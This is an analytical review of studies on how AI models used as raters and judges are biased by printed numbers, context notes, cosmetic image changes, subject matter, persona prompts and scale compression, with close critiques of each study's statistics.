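In all five models, the best probe for the printed number was at least 99.9 per cent accurate. When probes at the middle layers made mistakes, they tended to confuse neighbouring numbers, such as 4 and 6, which suggests that the layers represent the order of the numbers as well as the digits.

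Shalankin argues that reading text and representing visual quality are separate abilities, because the best layer for predicting the score is deeper than the layer where accuracy on the number levels off. The paper claims this for all five models, but in Gemma-3-4b both are layer 34. A simpler explanation for the gap in the other four is that the second set of probes predicts the model's own score, not an outside measure of quality, and a model's answer should become easier to predict as its calculation nears its end.

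The paper also uses cosine similarity to compare each layer's list for a photograph with and without the printed text. A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and Shalankin treats a value above 0.95 as a sign that text and image have merged. Both Gemma models pass this threshold within the first two layers. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the similarity falls from 0.87 at layer 6 to 0.10 at layer 7, where the probe first reads the number reliably, and then rises again.

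A high similarity could equally mean that the text changed the list only slightly, and a small change may be enough to encode the number. In Gemma-3-4b, the similarity reaches 0.999 at layer 15, although the probe could already identify the number with 98 per cent accuracy at layer 12. The model's scores still shifted significantly.

### Why a readable number need not be a cause

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about the number, but not that later layers use this information to produce the score. A probe on the same layer might also predict whether a photograph was taken in Cairo or London, even if the city had no effect on the rating.

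Shalankin's probe identified the number written on the image with 99.98 per cent accuracy in Gemma-4-E4B, about as well as in any of the other models, yet this model's scores moved least. The difference in susceptibility must therefore come from how the models use the number, which the probes do not measure. Shalankin suggests that Gemma-4-E4B's unusual attention design may protect it, but this is a guess, because only six models were tested and they differ in many ways.

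Shalankin describes the findings as a causal account. Adding the printed text to a photograph changed the score, which supports a causal claim about the text. But Shalankin did not change anything inside the layers, so the findings about them are not causal. A causal test would replace a layer's list for a numbered photograph with its list for the clean one and check whether the score returned to its clean value. Shalankin names such experiments as future work.

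### Testing causes in text models

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) carried out such interventions on text models. They turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numeric options and put a sentence about a slot machine before each one. The sentence contained either a low or a high number. In the control version, they replaced the number with a string of X's of the same length, the text equivalent of an empty box.

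Low numbers lowered the average answer and high numbers raised it in all four models tested: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned version of each. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where a low number lowered the average answer by 14 per cent of the range of options and a high number raised it by 20 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were about 4 per cent in each direction.

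To find the cause, Owusu and colleagues measured the competition between two options:

m = raw score of the correct option − raw score of the option that matches the anchor

The raw score is the value that the model computes for an option before converting it to a probability. An anchor lowers *m* because it makes its own option more competitive. The researchers then proceeded in four steps:

1. Run the model on the control prompt and on the anchored prompt.
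2. Estimate how much each internal connection contributes to the difference in *m*, and rank the connections.
3. Run the control prompt again, keep the top-ranked connections as they are, and overwrite everything else with values from the anchored run.
4. Calculate how much of the difference in *m* the kept connections preserve.

share recovered = (m with the kept connections − m with none kept) ÷ (m in the control run − m with none kept)

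If the share is close to 1, the model behaves almost as it would without the anchor, even though most of its internal values come from the anchored run. Averaged over selections of different sizes, the share was between 0.915 and 0.971 for the best method of ranking connections, but only 0.602 to 0.714 when the same method ranked whole components. Anchoring in these models seems to depend more on particular connections between components than on any single biased component.

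The routes for low and high anchors overlapped by about two thirds, and those found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. They transferred less well between versions of a model. In Qwen2.5-7B with low anchors, the top 5 per cent of the model's own connections recovered 0.917 of the difference, while the top 5 per cent from its instruction-tuned version recovered 0.291. The important connections were in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models but in earlier layers of the Llama models. The connections involved in anchoring in one vision-language model would therefore probably be a poor guide to those in another.

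These results apply to one measure of anchoring. With high anchors, the change in *m* tracked the shift in the average answer fairly well for the base models (correlations of 0.73 and 0.75) but hardly at all for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.18). Nobody has shown that a model processes an 8 printed on a photograph through the same internal routes as an 8 in a sentence.

The number of options also affected how visible the bias was. Owusu and colleagues counted the questions on which the low anchor lowered the average answer and the high anchor raised it, which would happen 25 per cent of the time if shifts were random. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share was 2 per cent with two options, 40 per cent with five and 66 per cent with nine. With two options, high anchors lowered its average answer by 42 per cent of the range. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share stayed between 76 and 87 per cent regardless of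 the number of options. A test with few options can therefore miss anchoring in some models.

### Probabilities and confidence

Shalankin recorded only the written scores, which may miss small movements in a model such as Gemma-4-E4B. Valencia-Clavijo instead calculated the probability of every answer from 0 to 100 per cent and took the weighted mean. The experiment covered six small text models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. It used several questions about United Nations membership and pairs of anchors that were always 55 points apart. The higher anchor usually raised the weighted mean, but the size of the increase varied widely between models.

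Valencia-Clavijo also left out parts of the prompt in every possible combination to estimate how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer. This contribution did not always grow when the weighted mean rose, so the two measures can give different estimates of how strongly an anchor affects a model.

Probabilities may also help to predict which ratings an anchor will move. In *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, people followed anchors more when a quantity was hard to judge. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, similarly found that anchors moved versions of Llama and Qwen less when the models were more confident. Confident models resisted anchors equally well whether they were right or wrong.

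Resistance to printed numbers is therefore weak evidence of good judgement. The finding also suggests testing whether confidence makes vision-language models less sensitive to numbers printed on images. If it does, ratings should shift more for photographs where the model spreads its probability over several scores than for those where it puts nearly all of it on one.

### Asking for several estimates

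People can sometimes improve an estimate by making several and averaging them. Averaging reduces only noise, so it doesn't remove an anchor's pull on a model if all the estimates share that pull. When a model writes five estimates in one reply, the earlier ones are also in its context as it writes the later ones, so their noise may not be independent.

Jhang tested the method on current text models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with tasks for anchoring and four other biases. The models gave either one answer or five estimates with a weight for each. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed a difference in the expected direction. Only one of these differences, an increase in error for gpt-oss-120b, exceeded the smallest size that Jhang had defined as meaningful.

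A later experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2.05 to 3.88 percentage points. Using the weights to average the estimates, instead of counting each estimate equally, changed the same measures by less than 0.1 points, so the request itself seems to have made the estimates worse. The experiment was about probability calculations and the framing of questions, so it is only indirect evidence about anchors.

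Jhang's anchoring task is also a good model for a test with images, because it presents the same number in two ways. For each factual question, the anchors are the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5. One prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and another to a reliable reference source. The anchoring index uses logarithms, since the quantities differ greatly in size:

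index = ln(estimate with high anchor ÷ estimate with low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67. A model that answers 110 and 90 has an index of 0.20 ÷ 0.81 = 0.25. Subtracting the index for the random generator from the index for the reliable source shows whether the model takes the source into account.

Researchers could print an 8 on a photograph, once as a bus number and once as a score from a panel of photographers. If the model's rating moved toward 8 only with the panel's score, the model would be treating the number as evidence, perhaps wrongly if its task was to judge only the visible image. If the rating also moved toward 8 with the bus number, neither obedience nor trust in other people's opinions could explain that shift.

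## Context and cosmetic changes that should not matter

A rating can also shift when the cue contains no number to copy. The cue may be a sentence about the hospital that took an X-ray, a black border around a picture, or the subject of a photograph when the model is asked to rate only technical quality. Researchers usually report these effects as percentages or correlations, so converting them to rating points takes some arithmetic.

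### Where a medical image came from

Ouaari and colleagues asked 11 general and five medical models to rate images, and added notes to the requests. The ten notes described the age of the device, the hospital, and the skill, race or name of the person who took the image. The clean images came from seven collections, which included chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal scans and pictures of blood cells.

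The note about an old device lowered scores the most, and the note that placed the image in "a high world class medical institution" raised them the most. Pixelated images scored 2.647 on average, which implies an average of about 3.33 for clean images. The table uses 3.33 to convert the percentages to points.

| Change | Average effect | Approximate points |
|---|---|---|
| "World class" institution | +17.15% | +0.57 |
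| Old device | −14.7% | −0.49 |
| Pixelation | −20.58% | −0.69 |
| Changed brightness | −0.81% | −0.03 |

Praise for the hospital therefore moved scores about five sixths as far as pixelation did. The pixelation figure is an average over five levels of severity, so the heaviest pixelation probably moved them further. The two text results go in opposite directions, so a general reaction to any added sentence cannot explain both.

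The figures in points for the two sentences are less certain than those for the damaged images, because the researchers may have averaged percentages across models, which would give more weight to models that gave lower ratings. LLaVA-Mistral-7B gave clean images 1.52 on average and MedGemma-27B gave them 3.99, so the same half-point rise would be 33 per cent for the first model and 13 per cent for the second.

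MedGemma-27B lowered its scores by 37.7 per cent, or about a point and a half, when the prompt mentioned an old device. It also responded more consistently to real image damage than any other model, and its scores for pixelated retinal photographs fell by 67.7 per cent. A model can evidently detect bad image quality and still give a lot of weight to a sentence about the equipment, so reliance on context need not come from poor vision. The smaller MedGemma-4B reacted to the old device almost identically (−37.78 per cent), which suggests that the effect comes from how Google built or trained the family and has little to do with size.

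The race results are the most ethically important, but the paper reports them in less detail than the others. Besides the prompts about a white doctor and a black doctor, two more attributed the image to Dr. Tom Johnson or Dr. Kwame Asante. Ouaari and colleagues present the results only in heatmaps and do not state the average effect of any of the four prompts in the text. Since the sentences about the institution and the old device had the largest average effects in each direction, the average for each of these four must lie between −14.7 and +17.15 per cent, which is consistent with either a large racial bias or none.

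The number to report is the average score with the black doctor minus the average score with the white doctor. The named doctors are weaker evidence because each group has only one name, so a difference might reflect those particular names.

Ouaari and colleagues recommend removing or anonymising such details before giving the image to a model. If a rating should depend only on the visible image, this loses no relevant information and works even if nobody knows which details affect the model. It cannot help when the cue is part of the image itself.

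### Cosmetic changes to generated images

Hwang and colleagues altered pictures in ways that should not improve how well they match a prompt. They first built a collection called FRAME, with 500 generated images, each paired with a prompt. It has 100 images each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. To get matches of varying quality, they changed some details of a prompt before sending it to the image generator DALL-E 3. For example, a prompt for three flamingos in a meadow might become one for four flamingos in a rainforest. People then scored how well each picture matched the original prompt, from 1 to 5, and the average score was 2.57.

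Eight judges scored the pictures from 0 to 5 before and after seven alterations:

1. a change in brightness
2. gamma correction, which mainly affects the midtones
3. the words "Reference Image" printed on the picture
4. a keyword from the prompt
5. the entire prompt
6. a black border
7. boxes drawn around the main objects

An eighth alteration, a beauty filter, applied only to pictures of people. The keyword and the boxes did not apply to outdoor scenes, which contained no separate objects.

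Printing the entire prompt had the most consistent effect. It raised the average score in all 40 combinations of judge and image group, by 0.04 to 1.39 points. The table averages the five groups for each judge.

| Judge | Average original score | Average shift with the prompt printed on the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | +0.21 |
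| GPT-4o | 1.28 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.40 | +0.27 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 3.13 | +0.64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.86 | +0.82 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | +0.82 |

The prompt asked about quality, coherence and relevance, so unwanted text across a picture should if anything have lowered the score. As with printed numbers, the judges may have relied on the words on the image instead of what it showed. GPT-4o's results support this, because its scores fell in all five groups when the text was "Reference Image" and rose in all five when it was the prompt. The content of the text must have mattered, although the two texts also differed in length and font size.

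The boxes had opposite effects on different judges. They raised GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes by 0.91 points, from 1.14 to 2.05, but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's scores in all four groups. The beauty filter changed scores by at most 0.15 points, raising them for four judges and lowering them for the other four. Hwang and colleagues write that some judges markedly prefer filtered faces, but one would expect an even split of small rises and falls if the filter had no consistent effect.

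### Percentages that reverse the order

The paper reports every shift as a percentage of the original average. Boxes around animals raised GPT-4o's average from 0.67 to 1.19, and printing the prompt on outdoor scenes raised LLaVA-1.5's from 2.86 to 3.99:

GPT-4o: (1.19 − 0.67) ÷ 0.67 = 77.9 per cent, or 0.52 points

LLaVA-1.5: (3.99 − 2.86) ÷ 2.86 = 39.5 per cent, or 1.13 points

The paper calculated the first percentage from unrounded averages. The first shift is twice as large as the second as a percentage, but less than half as large in points. GPT-4o's percentage is high mainly because its initial scores for the animal pictures were so low. The largest shift in points in the study, LLaVA-OneVision's 1.39 for animals with the prompt printed on them, is only 43.9 per cent.

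Measuring score rises in percentages rather than points affects the paper's conclusions about which judge to trust. Hwang and colleagues call Qwen2.5-VL the most robust because its scores rose by the smallest average percentage when an alteration worked. By the figures in their tables, that average is about 4.0 per cent for Qwen and 5.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. In points, GPT-4.1-mini has the smaller average rise, at 0.078 compared with 0.095 for Qwen.

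### How often chance would succeed

Hwang and colleagues also report how often each alteration succeeded, counting any rise in an image group's average score as a success. The alterations had 34 chances to succeed with each judge. They succeeded least often with GPT-4o-mini, at 22 of 34 (64.71 per cent), which the researchers describe as the strongest robustness.

If an alteration had no effect and only noise moved the averages, about half of them, or 17, would rise. Chance alone would produce 22 or more rises about 6 per cent of the time, so even this comparison would not clearly show that GPT-4o-mini had a bias.

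But the chance of a lucky success was much higher than a half for most alterations, because the researchers tried several versions of each and reported the one with the most impact. They tried 16 brightness levels, 16 gamma levels, five positions for each printed text and seven border widths. Suppose that none of *k* versions has any effect and that their averages are as noisy as the original's. The original is then the highest of *k* + 1 averages only once in *k* + 1 times, so:

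chance that the best version beats the original = k ÷ (k + 1)

This chance is 83 per cent for the printed texts, 88 per cent for the borders and 94 per cent for brightness and gamma. It stays at 50 per cent for the boxes and the beauty filter, which had one version each. Over the 34 combinations, a judge that no alteration affects would be expected to produce about 28 successes, or 82 per cent. Across all eight judges, the tables contain 218 successes out of 272, or 80 per cent.

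The calculation assumes that the "most impactful" version was the one with the highest average. That seems right, because for one group GPT-4o-mini's most impactful brightness level changed the average by 0.0 per cent, which could hardly be the largest change in either direction. Ties would lower the expected count somewhat. Even so, the success rate provides almost no evidence of bias.

The sizes of the shifts are better evidence. Picking the position with the largest shift out of five might add a few hundredths of a point to the average of 100 images, but it could not produce the shifts of half a point or more that the printed prompt caused in the LLaVA models. Selection could explain many of the smaller shifts seen with brightness and gamma changes in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. A fair test would choose the version on half of the images and measure its effect on the other half.

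### Whether the higher score was a worse one

Hwang and colleagues call the raised scores unfairly inflated. Some of these judges scored the originals well below the human ratings, however, so a rise could have brought their averages closer to those ratings. To check this, one has to allow for the different scales, since the judges could give a 0 and the people could not go below 1. Stretching the judges' range to fit the human one gives:

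converted score = 1 + 0.8 × judge's score

| Judge, images and alteration | Judge's average | Converted average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, animals, boxes | 0.67 → 1.19 | 1.54 → 1.95 | 2.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, animals, printed prompt | 2.12 → 2.24 | 2.70 → 2.79 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, outdoor scenes, printed prompt | 2.86 → 3.99 | 3.29 → 4.19 | 2.84 |

With or without converting the scales to match, the boxes brought GPT-4o's average closer to the human one, and the printed prompt took LLaVA-1.5's further away. Qwen's average moved closer without the conversion but further away with it. We cannot be sure which comparison is right, because the judges may not have treated 0 as equivalent to a human 1. The people also rated only how well the picture matched the prompt, whereas the judges had to consider its quality too.

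A uniform rise in scores would also produce a better average, so the average does not show that individual scores improved. But the boxes, which one of the researchers drew by hand around the objects, may have made it easier for a model to count three flamingos, for example. If so, the scores should correlate more closely with the human ratings after the change. FRAME contains the human scores needed to test this, but the paper deliberately reports no correlations with them because its subject is robustness.

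Whatever the answer, the rise in ratings is a bias if only some of the images are altered. A developer who printed the prompt on every image would score up to a point higher than a competitor whose unaltered images matched their prompts equally well.

### Pairs, combinations and warnings

The researchers ran their further tests only on GPT-4.1-mini, one of the least affected judges. In the first test, they generated a second picture for each prompt with the same settings and asked the model which of the two was better. Before any alteration, the first set of pictures won no more often than the second in four of the five image groups. When the researchers printed the prompt on the pictures in the first set, that set won more often in all four groups.

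That result is striking because the judge's scores had risen by only 0.05 to 0.15 points in these groups. Two pictures from the same generator and prompt are likely to be close in quality, so a small advantage can decide many comparisons. A small change in the win rate can also reverse the majority if the two sets started nearly level.

Combining two alterations had a larger effect than using one. For indoor scenes, a border alone raised the average by 0.23 points and the printed prompt alone raised it by 0.15. Together they raised it by 0.31, somewhat less than the sum of their separate effects. These figures again come from the most effective pair in each group.

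Hwang and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one prompt, they told the judge to ignore superficial changes that do not affect the match, and in another, they asked it to reason step by step before scoring. The table gives the averages over the four groups to which all seven alterations applied.

| | Standard prompt | Warning | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
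| With a border | 1.50 (+10.4%) | 1.40 (+10.1%) | 1.85 (+7.4%) |
| With the prompt printed | 1.44 (+5.8%) | 1.34 (+5.3%) | 1.83 (+6.0%) |
| Average shift, all seven alterations | +0.07 points | +0.07 points | +0.09 points |

With step-by-step reasoning, the effect of the border went from 0.14 to 0.13 points. As a percentage it fell further, from 10.4 to 7.4 per cent, but nearly all of that drop comes from the higher score that the original images received. The average shift over all seven alterations was slightly larger with reasoning, partly because the boxes, which had made almost no difference with the standard prompt, now added 0.07 points.

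The test also favored both remedies. The researchers used the versions of each alteration that had raised scores most with the standard prompt, and chance had probably inflated some of those increases. The effects should therefore have shrunk a little under any new prompt, even a useless one, so the warning's failure to reduce the average shift is strong evidence against it, at least for this judge.

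Another approach is to train the judge. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a method that minimally edits responses to introduce isolated errors of perception, then trains a judge on these examples. The trained judges agreed better with human evaluations. But the edits are to the responses rather than the images, so it is unclear whether such a judge would also learn to ignore a border.

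### When the subject of the picture affects its quality score

Researchers can test whether a border affects a model's ratings by removing it from the picture. They cannot remove the subject, so it is harder to test whether a model rates a photograph as sharper because of its subject. Two photographs of different subjects may also differ in quality, and researchers need human reference scores to tell whether they do.

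Chen, Pan and colleagues, in *Mitigating Perception Bias* (2026), compared sets of photographs with different subjects but similar human quality scores. The model mPLUG-Owl3 consistently rated one set above the other. They attribute this to training on tasks such as captioning, which reward a model for recognising what a picture shows, however blurred it is.

Their correction, called Q-Debias, needs no further training. It gives the model a deliberately spoiled copy of the picture as a point of comparison:

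1. Make four copies of the photograph, one each with zoom blur, spatter, excessive colour saturation and fog. The subject should remain recognisable.
2. Show the model one spoiled copy and the original. State that the first image has poor quality and ask, "How about the visual quality of the second image?"
3. Record the probability of "good" relative to "poor" as the answer.
4. Repeat this for the other three copies and take a weighted average.

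score = w₁ × p₁(good) + w₂ × p₂(good) + w₃ × p₃(good) + w₄ × p₄(good)

The weights add up to 1. A copy gets more weight if the model is more confident that it shows the same object as the original.

The idea is that a model's bias toward a subject should affect the spoiled copy as well as the original. If the model must rate a foggy picture of a puppy as poor, it can no longer give the original a high score just for the puppy. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the matching copies with spoiled pictures of unrelated subjects. On the LIVE Challenge photograph collection, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.794 with matching copies, 0.721 with the ordinary prompt and 0.493 with unrelated pictures.

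| Collection | Ordinary prompt | Q-Debias |
|---|---|---|
| LIVE Challenge | 0.721 | 0.794 |
| KonIQ-10k | 0.672 | 0.838 |
| AGIQA-3k (generated images) | 0.596 | 0.717 |
| KADID-10k (artificial distortions) | 0.315 | 0.700 |
| SPAQ (smartphone photographs) | 0.767 | 0.867 |

The researchers compared the types of damage on LIVE Challenge and AGIQA-3k, so the gains on those two datasets may be slightly too high. The gains on the other three datasets do not have this problem and are mostly larger. The method also helped several other models, though unevenly. DeepSeek-VL2's rank correlation on AGIQA-3k rose from 0.606 to 0.759, while BakLLaVA's fell from 0.480 to 0.460.

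Most of the benefit seems to come from giving the model a spoiled copy of the same picture to compare with, although Chen and colleagues argue that the copies do not work properly without the special wording. When they showed the model the same two images and simply asked it to rate the second one, the correlation on LIVE Challenge was 0.784. This plain request achieved between 80 and 88 per cent of the full method's gain in rank correlation on LIVE Challenge, KonIQ-10k and AGIQA-3k.

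All of these results are correlations, which do not change if every score rises by the same amount. A spoiled copy could easily have that effect, because an ordinary photograph may look better next to a foggy one. Suppose a model's scores run from 0 to 1 and its average errors are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Subject | Error with the ordinary prompt | Error with a spoiled copy |
|---|---|---|
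| Puppies | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| Car parks | −0.20 | +0.30 |

The spoiled copy has removed the difference between subjects, so the correlation will rise. But the model's scores are now 0.30 too high for everything, and anyone who applies a fixed cut-off will accept many more bad pictures. To show what Q-Debias does to magnitude bias, researchers would have to put the model's scores on the human scale and report the average signed error for each subject, before and after the correction.

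### Rating a photograph as someone else

In the last group of tests, the cue is the identity that the prompt gives the model. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) had 19 models judge the photographs in PARA, with and without a prompt opening such as "As a [demographic]". The identities covered two genders, five age bands and five levels of education. The models rated technical quality and beauty as "positive", "normal" or "negative". In a third task, they chose which of eight emotions the photograph evoked.

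Unlike the hospital's reputation, the viewer's identity could reasonably affect the rating, even though it does not change how sharp a photograph is. The prompt asked for the judgement of a particular kind of person and told the model to use the extra information, adding "only use it implicitly". A model that answered differently for men and women was therefore following instructions. Its answers are biased only if the difference does not match how men and women actually respond.

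The study's first measure ignores actual responses and counts any difference between identities. For each answer, it takes the share of photographs that received the answer under one identity and subtracts the average share for all identities of that kind:

identity frequency disparity = sum of |share for one identity − average share| ÷ (kinds of identity × possible answers)

The measure treats the three answers as unordered categories, so it hides the size of a shift. In this invented example, the model answers as a woman and, in two different cases, as a man:

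| Answer | As a woman | As a man, case 1 | As a man, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Normal | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Negative | 10% | 20% | 10% |

If age and education make no difference, the disparity is 0.20 ÷ 9 = 0.022 in both cases. Scoring the answers as +1, 0 and −1 gives the woman an average of 0.40 in both cases and the man 0.20 in the first and 0.30 in the second, so the shift is twice as large in the first case. Swapping the men's and women's answers would also leave the disparity unchanged. Because the formula does not divide by the number of identities, splitting age into more bands can raise the disparity.

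Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. In a second test with 11,723 artworks, the disparity for the InternVL2.5 family fell steadily with model size, from 0.465 at 2 billion parameters to 0.202 at 38 billion. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a disparity of 1.152, and Q-Insight, a version of that model trained to score images, had 0.616.

The second measure supports the conclusion less well. It checks whether each identity accounts for an equal share of the times a model gave a certain answer for a certain type of picture. For gender, it fell from 0.648 in the smallest of these InternVL2.5 models to 0.225 in the 26-billion-parameter model, then rose to 0.468 in the largest. The largest model also did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one on age, geography and education.

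Rare answers may explain part of this conflict. If a model calls 3 of 1,000 pictures "negative" when answering as a man and 1 of 1,000 when answering as a woman, 75 per cent of the negative answers come from the man. That is a large imbalance on the second measure but a very small one on the first, because only two pictures in 1,000 got a different answer.

The third measure compares the models' answers with people's scores. People scored PARA's photographs from 1 to 5, and the researchers divided this range into three equal bands to match the models' answers. They then calculated how similar each model's answers were to those of each group of people, and subtracted the average similarity for all groups of the same kind, such as all age groups. When the prompt didn't include an identity, 17 of the 19 models were closer to women than to men in all three tasks. For beauty, 17 were closest to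 people aged 22 to 25, and 17 were closest to people with a university education.

These counts do not show how far ahead one group was, and with two genders, one will nearly always be ahead. The researchers give more detail for emotions, where adding the gender to the prompt reversed the pattern and brought 17 models closer to men. Their table of 15 models shows that the median model's similarity to men rose by only 0.018 relative to its similarity to women, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose by 0.405. In 13 of the 15, similarity to women's answers fell in absolute terms, so most of these models described women's emotional responses less accurately when prompted to answer as a woman. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, chose "fear" more often for women, for younger people and for people with less education.

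A test with numbers could measure the same problem in points. Researchers would ask for a rating from 1 to 5 under each identity and compare the model's gap with the real one:

excess gap = (model's average as a woman − model's average as a man) − (women's average − men's average)

If a model rated the photographs 0.30 points higher when answering as a woman, and women rated them 0.05 points higher than men did, the excess would be 0.25 points. PARA already contains the human data needed for this calculation, with individual ratings from 438 people.

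## Compression, severity and habits in using the scale

Some distortions in a model's ratings do not depend on a particular cue. A model may avoid the ends of the scale, score everything too low, or favour a few numbers regardless of the image. Researchers cannot measure these habits by removing a cue from the image, so they usually need reference scores.

### Scoring drawings of clocks

Doctors who suspect dementia sometimes ask a patient to draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Zhang and colleagues took such drawings from a long-running study of Americans aged 65 and over. Each drawing had a human score from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers picked 100 drawings at each level except 0, for which their test set had only 97. They gave four commercial models each drawing with a short description of the six levels. For comparison, they trained several vision models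 on other drawings from the same study. The best was a vision transformer, a neural network that processes an image in patches.

| Model | Average absolute error | Within one point | Drawings worth 0–3 that scored 3 or lower | Drawings worth 4–5 that scored 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained vision transformer | 0.52 | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
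| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 31% |

GPT-5 did as well as the trained model on the share of ratings within one point. But it gave a 1 to most of the worst drawings and a 4 to most of the best. It gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 best drawings, and Gemini gave a 5 to only 3. Zhang and colleagues call this a central tendency effect, psychologists' term for human raters' tendency to avoid extreme scores. The term fits GPT-5 only loosely, because it mainly overused 1 and 4, which are next to the ends of the scale.

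The last column suggests that Gemini was harsh as well. It scored about 144 of the 200 good drawings at 3 or lower. Even if those included every drawing worth a 4, it scored at least 44 of the 100 best drawings two or more points too low.

Zhang and colleagues argue that errors at the ends of the scale matter most for screening. But they treat a score of 3 or lower as a sign of impairment, and under that rule, scoring a 0 as 1 or a 5 as 4 does not change the result.

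### Examples, wording and a second set of drawings

The researchers then showed GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each level. The number of perfect drawings that got a 5 rose from 22 to 52, and the average error fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Without examples, the model probably lacked information about where people draw the line between "reasonably accurate" (4) and "accurate" (5). The examples helped less at the bottom of the scale, where the share of the worst drawings that got a 0 rose from 35 to 41 per cent.

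Zhang and colleagues also tested whether medical language was making the model cautious. A new prompt described it as an expert in image quality instead of neuropsychology. The average error rose to 0.82, and only 5 of the 100 best drawings got a rating of 5. They conclude that the compression became slightly stronger, but accuracy on the worst drawings hardly changed (37 per cent, up from 35). The model seems to have become stricter with the best drawings. The new prompt also told it to judge how accurately the drawing showed a clock at 11:10, a time that the published clinical prompt does not mention, and this alone could have made it stricter.

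GPT-5 made the same kind of errors on 386 drawings by Thai patients, so the pattern is not peculiar to the American collection.

### Why an ideal rater also compresses

Errors at the ends of a scale can only go inwards, as noted earlier. But even on a scale without ends, a rater who sees imperfectly should pull its scores towards the average. Suppose true scores average 2.5 and have variance *v*. The rater's impression of each drawing is the true score plus an error that also has variance *v*, so half of the variation in its impressions is noise. The guess with the smallest squared error is then:

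best guess = 2.5 + 0.5 × (impression − 2.5)

The covariance between guess and truth is 0.5*v*. The variance of the guesses is 0.5² × 2*v*, which is also 0.5*v*. A straight line fitted in each direction gives:

slope of guess on truth = 0.5v ÷ v = 0.5

slope of truth on guess = 0.5v ÷ 0.5v = 1

A doctor who sees a score of 3.5 has no reason to adjust it, because drawings that get 3.5 deserve 3.5 on average. This is true even though drawings that deserve a 4.5 get 3.5 on average, which looks like compression.

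Zhang and colleagues plotted only GPT-5's average score at each true level, which corresponds to the first slope. Their counts also allow a partial check of the reverse, the average true level at each score. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 drawings whose true level was 5 and to 26 whose true level was 4, so the drawings it scored 5 had an average true level of at most about 4.5. Its 5s were too generous on average, even though it gave too few of them to the best drawings.

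The same two counts suggest that the compression is a problem of perception, because a model that gives 5s about equally often to both groups is not distinguishing them, at least not in its scores. The researchers draw the opposite conclusion, on the grounds that the model can give a 5. Their argument works better at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 drawings that deserved it and to only 2 that deserved a 1. There the model seems to distinguish the two groups but to require too much evidence before giving a 0.

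That caution may be sensible outside the test. The 97 drawings worth a 0 were the only ones among the roughly 12,700 in the test set, or less than 1 per cent. When 0s are this rare, a rater should need stronger evidence before giving one. A sample with equal numbers of drawings at each level makes a cautious rater look worse than it would in ordinary use.

### Comparing GPT-5 with the trained model

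Every imperfect rater compresses its scores to some degree, so GPT-5 should be compared with another imperfect rater on the same drawings, in this case the trained model. The slope of GPT-5's scores was 0.049 lower than the trained model's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.002 to 0.096. Over the five points of the scale, this difference brings GPT-5's average scores for the worst and best drawings about a quarter of a point closer together. GPT-5 also had a larger share of inward errors (34.0 per cent against 25.6). The published p-values (0.020 and below 0.001) match one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would give about 0.04 and 0.002.

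Even the difference in inward errors may not reflect a stronger pull towards the middle, because both percentages are shares of all 597 drawings and GPT-5 made more errors overall. The published error figures imply that it missed the exact score on about 57 per cent of drawings, and the trained model on about 42 per cent:

GPT-5: 34.0 ÷ 57 ≈ 60 per cent of errors went inwards

trained model: 25.6 ÷ 42 ≈ 61 per cent of errors went inwards

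GPT-5's errors were therefore no more likely than the trained model's to be towards the middle of the scale. This undermines the claim that compression is an intrinsic tendency of language models, at least for GPT-5. Gemini and Claude compressed more, but Zhang and colleagues don't report this test for them.

### When a narrow spread is still too wide

The shrinkage argument also changes how to interpret a study of short videos. Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, asked 673 Americans to rate Instagram videos from 1 to 7 on 17 scales covering how emotional, dramatic and novel the videos seemed. Two models then predicted each person's ratings from the video and a profile of the person.

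Gemini 3 Flash's ratings averaged 2.66, against 3.51 for people. Qwen 3 Omni's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.82, against 1.43 for people, and Shrestha and colleagues call this a central tendency bias. But Qwen's ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with the human ones, and an ideal predictor with so little information would spread its ratings even less:

ideal standard deviation = correlation × human standard deviation = 0.24 × 1.43 = 0.34

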